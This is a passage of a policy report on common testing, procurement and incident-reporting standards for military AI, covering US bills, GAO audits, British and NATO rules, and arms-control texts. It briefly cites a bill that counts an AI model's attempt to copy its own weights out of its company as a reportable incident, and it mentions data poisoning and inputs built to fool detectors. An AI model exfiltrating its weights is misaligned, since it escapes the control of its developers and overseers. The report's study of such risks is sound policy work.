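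These companies would have to describe how they vet staff, control access to weights and protect their supply chains, and certify every 90 days that the information is still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report an incident that poses an acute risk to national security. Vincent writes that they would also have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour, but The Vanguard USA mentions a seven-day limit only for the Secretary of Defense to inform Congress after an urgent report. The bill was still in committee in October, and Congress may change the deadlines.

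The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, is less strict. It would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats, but vendors would not have to follow it.

When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a vendor benefits from not looking for incidents. A company that notices a theft after six months and reports it within 72 hours has complied. A common standard should therefore also require monitoring, and could test it by having a team attempt a harmless theft and measuring how long the vendor takes to notice. The standard should also define incidents precisely. Gillibrand's June bill is more precise than the word "material", for example because it counts a model's attempt to copy its own weights out of the company.

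### What common standards would ask of a vendor

A vendor's main duties could fit into six clauses. The numbers in this table are invented, apart from the 72 hours.

| Duty | Possible common clause | Nearest existing or proposed term |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | State the data sources, intended uses and known failures of each version | October 2026 templates |
| Test access | Let the buyer's testers run each version on hidden test data | Pre-deployment tests in Gillibrand's June bill |
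| Notice of changes | Give 30 days' notice of a new version and 24 hours' notice of an urgent repair | Civil procurement clause of October 2026 |
| Incident reports | Report acute incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and monitor for them | Banks-Gillibrand bill |
| Audit | Open access logs and training records to inspectors once a year | CMMC and the software instruction |
| Continuity | Keep the accepted version working for 12 months after a contract ends | June 2026 presidential memorandum |

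The civil clause comes from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, and took effect on 19 October. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that it covers some purchases of language models and requires notice of model changes and incidents, along with plans for leaving a vendor. The clause doesn't apply to the Pentagon's own purchases. A contractor remains responsible even if another company controls the model, so the contractor has to get the same promises from that company. This would be hard for a small software firm that rents a frontier model on standard terms.

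Notice of changes matters because test results apply only to the version tested. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) lists as an open question whether retraining a model counts as ordinary maintenance or falls outside the contract. Goussac and Boulanin describe the same difficulty with "AI as a service", in which the supplier updates the model continuously and the buyer never has a finished product to certify. A common standard could resolve this by requiring vendors to number each version and let the buyer keep the old one until the new one passes. The 90-day certificates in the Banks-Gillibrand bill would be too infrequent to cover every version, because a vendor might release several between certificates.

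False claims about any of these duties could be costly under existing law. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment. The National Law Review article warns that overstating accuracy could create liability under the act. A precise standard would make such cases clearer, because it is easier to establish whether a system passed 299 trials than whether it is "highly accurate".

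### Trade secrets and cost

Vendors fear rules that might pass their model weights and training data to a competitor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), objects to proposals that would give the government broad rights in the technical data contractors deliver. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it was entitled to them. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds a default of broad government rights in both the House and Senate versions of the bill, though the Senate's is narrower.

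The objection to transferring ownership is reasonable, but most of the six duties don't require it. Testers can run a model on a sealed computer in the vendor's building, or through a connection that returns only the model's answers. Inspectors can read training records there without taking copies. Some checks require more access. Searching for deceptive inputs is far more effective with the weights, and a buyer can't rule out data poisoning by reading only the vendor's summary of its training data. A standard could limit these deeper checks to targeting, autonomous weapons and nuclear warning, and assign them to inspectors who hold security clearances and face penalties for disclosure.

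Small firms have the strongest complaint about cost. If compliance cost $300,000 a year, it would use up 30% of a $1 million contract but only 0.3% of a $100 million one. Contractors are already resisting other new demands. Federal News Network's *Three initiatives causing industry new concerns about DoD acquisition reforms* (2026) quotes David Berteau, a former Pentagon acquisition executive, who thinks new rules on disclosing costs and prices show that the department doesn't trust industry. Those rules don't concern AI, but the same companies would have to comply with both them and the AI standards. The Senate was worried enough about CMMC to seek a report on small firms' compliance, according to Friedman (2025), in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*.

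The $100 million threshold in the Banks-Gillibrand bill protects small firms, but their mistakes can still cause serious failures. A company with a $2 million contract to label images could poison every detector trained on them. It would make more sense for a standard to base duties on the harm a component could do, with the government paying for the assessment if the vendor is small.

Mondaq's *FY2026 NDAA Aims To Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* reports that another provision of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to list the defence clauses that may apply to commercial subcontractors, and bars it from requiring contractors to pass on any others. If the AI security clause isn't on the list, the rules could bind a prime contractor but not the commercial company that supplied its data.

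A shared standard should lower costs for a vendor that sells to several countries, but not for one that sells only to its own government. If ten allies each demanded their own $300,000 assessment, the vendor would pay $3 million. If they all accepted one assessment and each added $20,000 of national checks, it would pay $500,000.

### Conflicting rules and control over use

US vendors may have to report AI incidents under several systems. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes a bill that would require AI companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. *Congress moves at tech pace* compares two other federal proposals, with limits of 15 days and 72 hours. The different deadlines are inconvenient but compatible, because a vendor can meet them all by sending the same report everywhere within 72 hours. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation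 and Technology Legislative Summary* presents the 2026 act as harmonising cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts, so Congress at least accepts that inconsistent requirements are a problem.

Real contradictions are more likely between different countries' rules. A British vendor might learn of a flaw on a classified British network that also affects the version it sells to the United States. American rules could then require a report that British secrecy law forbids. A shared standard could prevent this by naming the authority that receives the first report and decides what the other countries may see.

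Vendors also want a say in how customers use their models, which was the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 opposes this, demanding contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, as quoted in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). Commanders have good reason to want such clauses, because an enemy could use a vendor's remote off switch even if the vendor never did.

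Taken literally, though, the clause could also stop a vendor from repairing a security flaw. A better clause would let the vendor offer a change but leave testing and installation to the buyer. The vendor then could not interrupt a mission, but could still negotiate limits on use before signing.

Vendors depend on buyers for security too. On a classified network, the vendor may be unable to see how its model behaves, so only the armed forces can notice an attack or a strange failure. Every duty in the table falls on the vendor, but a common standard should also require the buyer to pass on evidence of faults, with secret details removed. Otherwise the vendor can't repair those faults for any customer.

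### Whether a published baseline helps attackers

Publishing one set of requirements would help attackers work out what it omits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 100 attempts a year on weaknesses the requirements cover and 100 on other weaknesses, and that 40% of each kind succeed, for a total of 80 successes. After publication, vendors repair most of the covered weaknesses, so only 5% of attempts on those succeed, and attackers shift 80 attempts a year from these to the others. They now succeed once against the covered weaknesses and 72 times against the others, for a total of 73.

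So the baseline still helps, but much less than its effect on the covered weaknesses suggests. If attackers switched every attempt to the other weaknesses, they would succeed 80 times, as before. Publication does harm in this example only if attackers try more often or vendors neglect whatever the baseline leaves out. If neglect raised the success rate against the other weaknesses to 50%, the total number of successes would rise to 91.

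Any shared test creates a serious risk that vendors will neglect weaknesses it does not list. A standard can counter this by requiring open-ended attacks by an outside team as well as the listed checks, and by adding new weaknesses to the list as incident reports reveal them.

Keeping the baseline secret would be difficult and costly. Hundreds of companies in several countries would need copies, and some of them have no staff with security clearance. Ordinary laboratories couldn't certify products against it, just as they can't against NATO's restricted policies. The NIST requirements behind CMMC are already public. Cryptographers have long designed ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. The same reasoning applies to rules on access and encryption, but less well to detectors, because an enemy who learns how a detector works can look for inputs that fool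 it.

Some information should therefore stay secret even if the baseline is public, including the test images, the attacks that succeeded and each vendor's results. A list of weaknesses needs more protection than a list of requirements. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a proposal for the National Security Agency to produce both, by identifying vulnerabilities in advanced AI and issuing guidance against theft and sabotage. The reports under the Banks-Gillibrand bill would be more sensitive still, because a Pentagon file recording who can access the weights at every frontier laboratory would be more useful to a spy than any published standard. The June House amendment suggests a way to divide the material, with a public report and a classified annex.

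## What states and alliances would have to do

A common standard cannot affect what troops use until each state has people with the authority, skills and money to apply it. Requiring vendors to allow tests or report thefts, for example, has little effect if the buyer has nobody to run the tests or read the reports.

### What a state needs first

A state that required a vehicle detector to complete 299 trials without a miss would need someone with the power to refuse to field a detector that fails. That person shouldn't report to the manager whose schedule the refusal would delay. The state would also need testers, ranges and people to collect the secret test images. At four live trials a day, testing ten detectors would occupy one range for about two years.

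A state will sometimes have good reason to field a detector that hasn't met the standard, so it needs a waiver procedure. Each waiver should specify the requirement being waived, the reason, the limits on the detector's use and the date the waiver expires. Without a procedure like this, commanders in a war will probably ignore the standard altogether.

After an accident, investigators from outside the programme must be able to get the logs and publish what they learn, or at least share it with allies. The ministry has to budget for all of this before it signs the contract.

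### What GAO found at the Pentagon

The United States has far more money for this than its allies do. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, Congress's auditor, examined how the Pentagon applies its policy on "Responsible AI". The policy's six tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, cover such matters as oversight, testing and monitoring. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

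GAO also surveyed officials about ten projects, out of 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February. The ten included automatic target recognition and software agents. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives some of the answers:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
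- Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six who identified risks may simply have looked harder than the other four. The answers about requirements are more worrying, because testers check a system against its requirements and may never examine what the requirements leave out. The answers about monitoring also matter, because drift could go unnoticed.

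The survey can't show how common these problems are across the Pentagon. GAO selected the ten projects, some were at an early stage, and officials described their own work. The survey also didn't measure whether the ten systems work. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo and don't have the force of a Pentagon instruction.

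The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while their parent office was being restructured. The armed services and defence agencies do most of the testing, but part of the division's job is to help them do it consistently. The working council it runs for this purpose did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, four of the ten organisations GAO surveyed had problems that closer collaboration could have eased.

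Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026. If each of the seven vacant posts cost $250,000 a year, filling them all would take about 0.013% of that.

The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing needs. It hadn't done either by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the review appeared. A more telling case is GAO's older recommendation that the Pentagon set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. A ministry needs to know who its AI staff are before it can say how many testers it lacks. The Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no update.

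The Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of all weapons has also shrunk. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, expecting the changes to save $300 million a year. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for prototypes. The office's staff warned that the military services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law. Most of those projects may not involve AI, but a common test requirement would need the same kind of independent office to enforce it.

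### The January 2026 strategy and its waivers

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, ordered its staff to adopt AI faster. New commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and a vendor's ability to support this should be a main criterion in choosing models. Officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, certification, and authorisations to operate. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

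The memo doesn't abolish testing, and many of the barriers may be redundant paperwork. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth describing barriers in these areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". That view could justify removing an unnecessary form, but it could also justify dropping a test that would have found a fault. The memo doesn't say how the board should distinguish between the two, and it doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or inform allies.

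Congress has written some operational and live-fire tests for major weapons into law, and the board can't waive those. But it could presumably waive a common AI standard that the Pentagon adopted through its own regulations, even if those regulations carried out a NATO agreement. Congress could prevent this by putting the duty to test into law and leaving the technical details to a standard that experts can revise.

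Whether 30 days is enough depends on the system. Testers can run thousands of stored questions through a language model in a few hours, so the deadline leaves time to test one that summarises documents. A model that steers a drone has to be tested in flight. At four flights a day, one range can complete 120 in 30 days, enough to show that the failure rate is below about 2.5% if none fails. At the same pace, ten ranges would need eight days to complete the 299 flights without failure that would show a rate below 1%. The deadline therefore makes test capacity more valuable while the Pentagon is cutting the staff who oversee testing.

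The memo's measurements may also discourage caution. Project leaders must report each month how quickly they deploy systems, so an official who delays a system to correct a fault would look slow. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. A good measure of mission effect would count failures, but the memo doesn't require this.

Other parts of the memo support common standards. It directs programme managers to require modular interfaces, with enough documentation for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. It also calls for "rapid ATO reciprocity", where one part of the Pentagon quickly accepts another's authorisation to operate a system. That is sensible only if both have asked for comparable evidence, as a common standard would require.

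### Guidance that is hard to turn into a plan

A programme office that wants to test its AI properly also has to work out which rules apply. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined this for the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They followed two invented programmes through the planning documents that the Pentagon requires. One was for an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. The other was for ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

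In an assessment of five concerns, the rules gave the AI programme's staff direct instructions only on testing. They gave general instructions on data, cybersecurity and traceability, updates and monitoring, and human oversight. The ordinary programme had fewer difficulties, because existing rules cover data with a known owner and software that changes only when someone releases a new version.

Even the good rating for testing depends on staff finding the right document. The core instructions cover software testing in general, and separate guidance from the Pentagon's digital and AI office explains how to test a model whose behaviour varies with conditions. A team that overlooks that guidance could follow the core instructions and still plan the wrong tests.

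The rules don't clearly require a record that links each fielded version to its data, training settings, model weights and other software. Lugo and Davis warn that without this record, a team investigating why the targeting system chose a wrong target might be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a hacked program or a flaw in another company's component.

One analyst made all the ratings, so another expert might have rated some items differently. The study also covers only planning, and it used rules collected in November 2025, before the January memo. But its recommended remedy, an AI branch of the existing pathway with more specific planning documents, would cost little compared with new ranges. A common standard could supply much of the missing content. For example, the planning document for updates could cite a clause that specifies when a model needs retesting.

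### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress could make some of these measures compulsory through the annual defence policy bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House of Representatives passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026. The Senate's armed services committee had approved a different version in June, but a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, and the Senate had taken no further step by the time of the House vote. Both chambers must approve the same text before it becomes law, so the bill's AI provisions may still change or disappear.

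The House version would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and repair AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. This would be useful even without a common standard, because nobody now knows how often military AI causes accidents or how much harm they do. The programme could also give testers real failures to turn into test cases. Its value to allies would depend on whether the Pentagon shared the reports and whether units reported their mistakes honestly.

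The same bill includes a framework for rapidly deploying AI models. It would speed up the process of connecting, authorising and governing models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The two measures could work well together if an incident report could halt a deployment. If they ran separately, the Pentagon might keep deploying a model while another office investigated its failures.

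MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee's version of the bill would standardise how all the armed services manage cybersecurity risk, with common guidance and rules for carrying it out. That would make it easier for one service to accept another's security approval, but it wouldn't measure how often an AI model is wrong.

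Congress also has ways to enforce its orders. According to Field, the Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. A similar clause could restrict travel until the Pentagon filled its testing posts, though officials could satisfy it by appointing unqualified people.

### Britain's JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence has a more detailed internal rulebook, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow. The directive covers a system's whole life, from planning and data to testing and use. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how that organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Project teams must assess their risks, and riskier projects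 need approval from more senior people.

JSP 936 therefore makes a named person responsible, which the American tenets alone did not do. But like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, it sets no pass marks and doesn't bind allied ministries.

It is also unclear how well the ministry follows the directive. No public survey of British projects comparable to GAO's appears to exist. The appointment of senior officers shows that the ministry has started to apply it, but not that any of these officers has refused to approve an unsafe system.

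A British aircraft accident showed how little safety paperwork can prove. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to show that it was acceptably safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open", while officials treated the work as complete.

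In response, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence but independent of the people who buy and fly aircraft. It can withhold approval for an aircraft to fly. Accident investigators now work separately from the units involved, and the ministry publishes many of their findings. An AI system that flies an aircraft comes under this regime, but a program that ranks targets in a headquarters generally doesn't. Giving a regulator similar powers over such programs would improve safety more than adding another chapter to JSP 936.

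### NATO's certification standard

NATO tried to write something closer to a common standard. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which includes representatives of the allies, met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions check that new projects complied with international law and NATO's values. NATO expected it to be ready by the end of that year.

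NATO doesn't appear to have published a finished standard since, though it may have circulated one among governments. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 listed an alliance-wide system for testing AI as a goal it had yet to achieve, partly through test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's programme for new defence technology.

The delay may be due more to the board's brief than to technology. Certifying that a product accords with values is difficult because companies can disagree about what counts as evidence. The board also can't stop a member from fielding anything. If the allies had asked it for a way to test one class of vehicle detector, they would have had a much smaller document to agree on.

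Ten of NATO's 32 members that use the same detector could start by agreeing on one test method and accepting one another's results, as NATO members already do for electronic components. If each ally ran 299 failure-free trials and kept the results secret, it would know only that the failure rate was below 1%. Pooling all 2,990 trials would show them that the rate was below about 0.1%. Pooling works only if the allies test the same version and draw their trials from the same conditions, so they need a common method first.

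The allies would also have to tell one another when they waived a test. If the Pentagon waived one for a drone that finds targets for Polish artillery, the Polish gunners would need to know. A short notice could name the test without explaining the waiver or revealing where American forces planned to use the drone.

NATO can act faster when it buys systems for itself. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven, the American targeting and intelligence software, from Palantir for its operational headquarters. NATO said it completed the purchase only six months after setting the requirement. It could attach test and reporting conditions to its next contract of this kind without waiting for any member to ratify an agreement, and national ministries could then copy the clauses.

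### States that import military AI

Many states buy armed drones and targeting software from abroad and will never write a standard of their own. They could still use their purchase contracts to hold vendors to the same six duties that a common standard would impose, from documentation to continuity. They could also insist on running the systems without a connection to the vendor's computers.

The importer should also test the system in its own conditions, but it doesn't have to repeat the seller's whole programme. Fifty-nine local trials without a failure would show that the failure rate there is below 5%, and would take about 15 days at four flights a day. They wouldn't confirm a claimed failure rate of 1%, but they would usually expose a detector that had become much worse.

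Under the US Foreign Military Sales programme, the Pentagon buys equipment for a foreign state and generally uses the same contract clauses and inspections as it does for itself, which gives the importer some protection. A common standard in Pentagon contracts could therefore apply to purchases by dozens of countries that had never discussed it. But a test that the Pentagon had waived for its own forces might also be missing from the evidence the importer receives, so the importer should ask for a list of waivers.

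A seller may ignore demands from a state that wants only ten drones, particularly if neighbouring states make none. Six states with similar terrain could make the same demands together, share one group of testers, and refuse any system whose maker won't cooperate. Competition between exporters would help them, since the maker of a good drone can win orders by proving that it works. However, a state facing invasion will accept any system it can get.

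### Whether testing costs more than it saves

Troops die while they wait for better equipment. In 2007 roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq, many of them in vehicles with flat undersides that caught the blast. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made mine-resistant trucks the Pentagon's highest-priority purchase, and it ordered thousands before it had finished testing them. More soldiers would probably have died if it had finished the tests first.

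AI strengthens the argument for speed because the technology improves quickly. If vendors release a better model every four months and testing takes one month, troops use an outdated model a quarter of the time. If testing takes four months, they are always a generation behind. A rival that skips the tests gets each model sooner and learns from using it, including things no test range would have revealed. The Department of War concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

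Whether an army should test a particular system before fielding it depends on how many lives the testing would save and how many would be lost during the delay. Suppose a new gun that shoots down drones would save four lives a month, and testing it takes three months. Waiting would mean 12 more deaths. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the gun has a serious fault that would kill 30 people unless testing found it. Testing would then save six lives on average, fewer than the 12 lost by waiting, so the army should field the gun at once.

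If the same test took one month, the delay would lead to only four deaths, and the army should test. It should also accept the three-month test if the fault might bring down an airliner carrying 200 people, because testing would then save 40 lives on average. The argument for speed is therefore strong when tests are slow and failures do limited harm, but weak when one failure could kill hundreds of people or start a war.

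The calculation also depends on the army knowing that the gun will save four lives a month, which it would normally learn by testing. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had hardly tested with live warheads, partly to save money. The torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep. Their magnetic exploders often went off too early or not at all, and the backup exploders could break when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood's staff demonstrated the depth error by firing a few torpedoes through a fishing net. Skipping the tests had given the Navy the weapon sooner, but it didn't find and correct the last of the main faults until late 1943, after almost two years of war.

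Supporters of common standards have three replies to the speed objection. One is that sharing results avoids repeated tests. In principle this saves time, and the January memo already accepts the idea for authorisations to operate. Six of the ten organisations in GAO's survey also said that sharing tools and lessons would help them. But armed forces find sharing difficult even within one country. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that an earlier GAO review had criticised the Pentagon's policies on collecting lessons from past purchases. Nobody has measured how much time allies would save.

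Another reply is that troops won't use systems they don't trust, so testing speeds up adoption. The Pentagon made this claim in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, and GAO repeats it, but GAO's survey doesn't test it. The Mark 14 torpedo offers some support, because several submarine captains secretly disabled its magnetic exploder against orders. But soldiers in Ukraine have readily used drones that had undergone little formal testing, because they could see for themselves which ones worked. Automation bias may also lead a headquarters to trust an untested program too much. The claim is therefore most plausible for equipment that fails visibly, and is a poor argument for testing software that makes mistakes nobody notices.

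The most convincing reply is that requirements can rise with risk. A standard could specify a maximum time for testing each kind of system, as in this example with invented limits:

| Use | Tests before fielding | Time limit for tests | Who may waive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting archive footage | Automated tests | 3 days | Project manager |
| Ranking targets for an officer | Automated tests and tests with operators | 30 days | Head of the armed service |
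| Attacking vehicles without approval of each target | The same, plus 299 live trials | 90 days | Defence minister |
| Nuclear warning | The same kinds of test, plus joint tests with existing sensors | None | Nobody |

The time limits would pressure the ministry to pay for enough testers. The system shouldn't pass automatically if the testers miss a deadline. The official in the last column would have to decide whether to waive the remaining tests, and would have to sign that decision.

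Better organisation could also shorten testing without removing any tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) examined how the Pentagon was modernising its tests to field weapons faster. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO found the Pentagon's policies weren't fully consistent with leading practices such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and using digital copies of a system. Testers who join a project only at the end are more likely to find faults when they are expensive to correct, and people then blame the test for the delay.

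Managers have an incentive to understate a system's risk level, because describing a targeting system as a tool for sorting images can save months. The authority that can refuse fielding should therefore assign the level itself. It should also assign a new level when troops find another use for the system, since software bought to search old footage can end up being used to choose targets without any change to its code.

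## Shared standards between rival states

Allies can send observers to one another's test ranges. The United States and China don't, and neither has much reason to trust what the other says about its weapons. How much trust they would need depends on what they commit to, and there are four possible levels of commitment:

1. A state publishes its own test policy.
2. Experts from both sides exchange methods, such as how they count failures or investigate accidents.
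3. Both states adopt the same standard, but each tests its own systems and keeps the results.
4. Each state lets foreign inspectors check that it has complied.

The United States has published Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's guidebook on testing AI, while no comparable Chinese or Russian guide appears to be public. But a published policy reveals little about any particular weapon. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive tests without announcing it, so a Chinese reader of the guidebook can't tell which tests a given drone went through.

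### The 22 practices of December 2024

Rivals have made the most progress on exchanging methods. CNAS says the 2024 white paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts came out of an academic "track 2" dialogue, in which participants don't represent their governments. Russians had attended earlier meetings, along with former diplomats, officers and intelligence officials from several countries.

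The full list, *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV*, labels the practices A to V. Fifteen cover design and deployment, and seven cover standards, incidents and trust between states. Testing should continue until a system is retired (D), and plans should specify how far testers will rely on simulation and how they will validate it (F). Testers should assess each part and the whole system, including its links to older equipment (K).

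The most demanding practice concerns language models (I). Their errors in weapon control and critical decision support must stay within "negligible limits", which testers must specify, but the paper doesn't suggest a figure. One army could allow one error in 1,000 while another could allow one in a million, and both would comply. Demonstrating the first limit with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, and demonstrating the second takes about 3 million.

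Three practices deal with failure in use. Tests should include fail-safe modes and rollback, a return to an earlier version (E). Plans should identify catastrophic errors and how to prevent, detect and correct them (M), and take special care with weapons that keep learning after deployment (N). None of the 22 practices mentions redundancy. A drone with one detector and a well-tested off switch could satisfy E, but the proposal for common standards would require a second means of detection.

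In the paper, experts ask governments to consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" (S). These could establish how severe an incident must be to require an investigation, how investigators get secret information, and how much they publish. The experts leave open whether foreigners could take part in investigations. They leave governments to decide which practices might become binding and how anyone would enforce them (U).

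Under the last practice, states would be guided by the precautionary principle until they have more experience with military AI. Thirteen months later, in a memo on adopting AI faster, the Pentagon ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. The white paper is good evidence that specialists from rival states can agree on methods, but it does little to show that their governments will follow them.

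### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are steps states take to avoid unintended war, mostly by telling each other what they are doing. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 paper for CNAS applies the idea to AI, proposing that governments publicly stress the importance of testing, publish their test processes, promote international test standards and share civilian research on AI safety. They model the publication of test processes on how the United States handles legal reviews of weapons. It urges other states to review new weapons strictly but doesn't release its own reviews.

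They also propose an agreement on autonomous craft, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It could include advance notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for questions about a craft's behaviour. The United States and China signed similar agreements about ships and aircraft in 1998 and 2014. Dangerous encounters have continued, though there might have been more without the agreements.

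Horowitz and Scharre warn that a code of conduct could disadvantage the side that follows it. They think democracies are more likely to comply with agreements they sign, partly because their bureaucracies enforce the rules internally. A common test standard would create the same problem if nobody checked compliance. The more law-abiding army would field its weapons later because it ran the tests, and its rival could falsely claim to have run them too.

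### What governments have endorsed

The table lists several political texts that mention the testing of military AI. Three come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The others are the US-led political declaration and two UN texts.

| Text | What it asks on testing | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, UN weapons convention, 2019 | Risk assessment and mitigation as part of design, testing and deployment | All parties by consensus, including the United States, China and Russia |
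| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | No specific test | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Rigorous testing within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life, plus a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves | 58 states by late 2024, but not China or Russia |
| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | National test protocols and accreditation | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
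| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | No specific test | 159 states in favour, with Russia and North Korea against |
| REAIM text agreed in A Coruña, February 2026 | Risk assessments and robust testing | 35 of the 85 states attending, but not the United States or China |

None of these texts sets a pass mark or a number of trials. The three that both the United States and China supported (the 2019 principles, the 2023 call to action and the 2024 UN resolution) have the least demanding provisions on testing. China accepted none of the other three, and the United States accepted all but the 2026 text, which came after a change of president.

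The REAIM process also produced an expert commission, which published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report calls on states to build responsibility into military AI from the start, test systems throughout their lives, and leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to humans. The commissioners served as individuals, so no government is committed to their recommendations.

At the UN, the 2024 resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General that collected states' views, and a second resolution in late 2025 arranged informal talks in Geneva. Talks on autonomous weapons are further along, but they show how hard it is to get the main arms producers to accept binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that most UN members supported a General Assembly resolution. But states are negotiating the actual rules under the UN weapons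 convention, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Any one of them can therefore block a text, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

In November 2026, nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier that week. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, expects the next two years of work to help determine which weapons states should ban and which they should allow under regulation. A technical annex on test methods could help states make that distinction even if the main text isn't binding.

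### Chinese and Russian positions

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to the UN weapons convention. In it, China asks states to improve the safety, reliability and controllability of AI, keep weapons under human control, and let humans suspend them at any time. It also asks states to manage military AI by level of risk and to avoid immature technologies that could have serious consequences. Managing AI by risk is compatible with stricter testing for riskier systems, but the paper doesn't specify a test.

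In 2022 China proposed a narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons. They would be lethal, operate without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve beyond what humans expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a working off switch is enough to make it acceptable. Testing whether the switch works under jamming would then be very important.

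Russia has argued in its papers to the convention that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. A common minimum time for operators to review a target would conflict with the second argument, but a common method for counting missed vehicles would not, because each army could still choose its own pass mark.

Russia is willing to promote international texts on civil AI. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that a UN General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution by 79 votes to 57, despite opposition from Western states. The resolution calls for wider access to AI technology for developing countries and explicitly excludes military uses.

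CNews reports that at the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority. These speeches are weak evidence of what China would accept in a detailed negotiation, because it loses little by calling for limits that the United States has already rejected.

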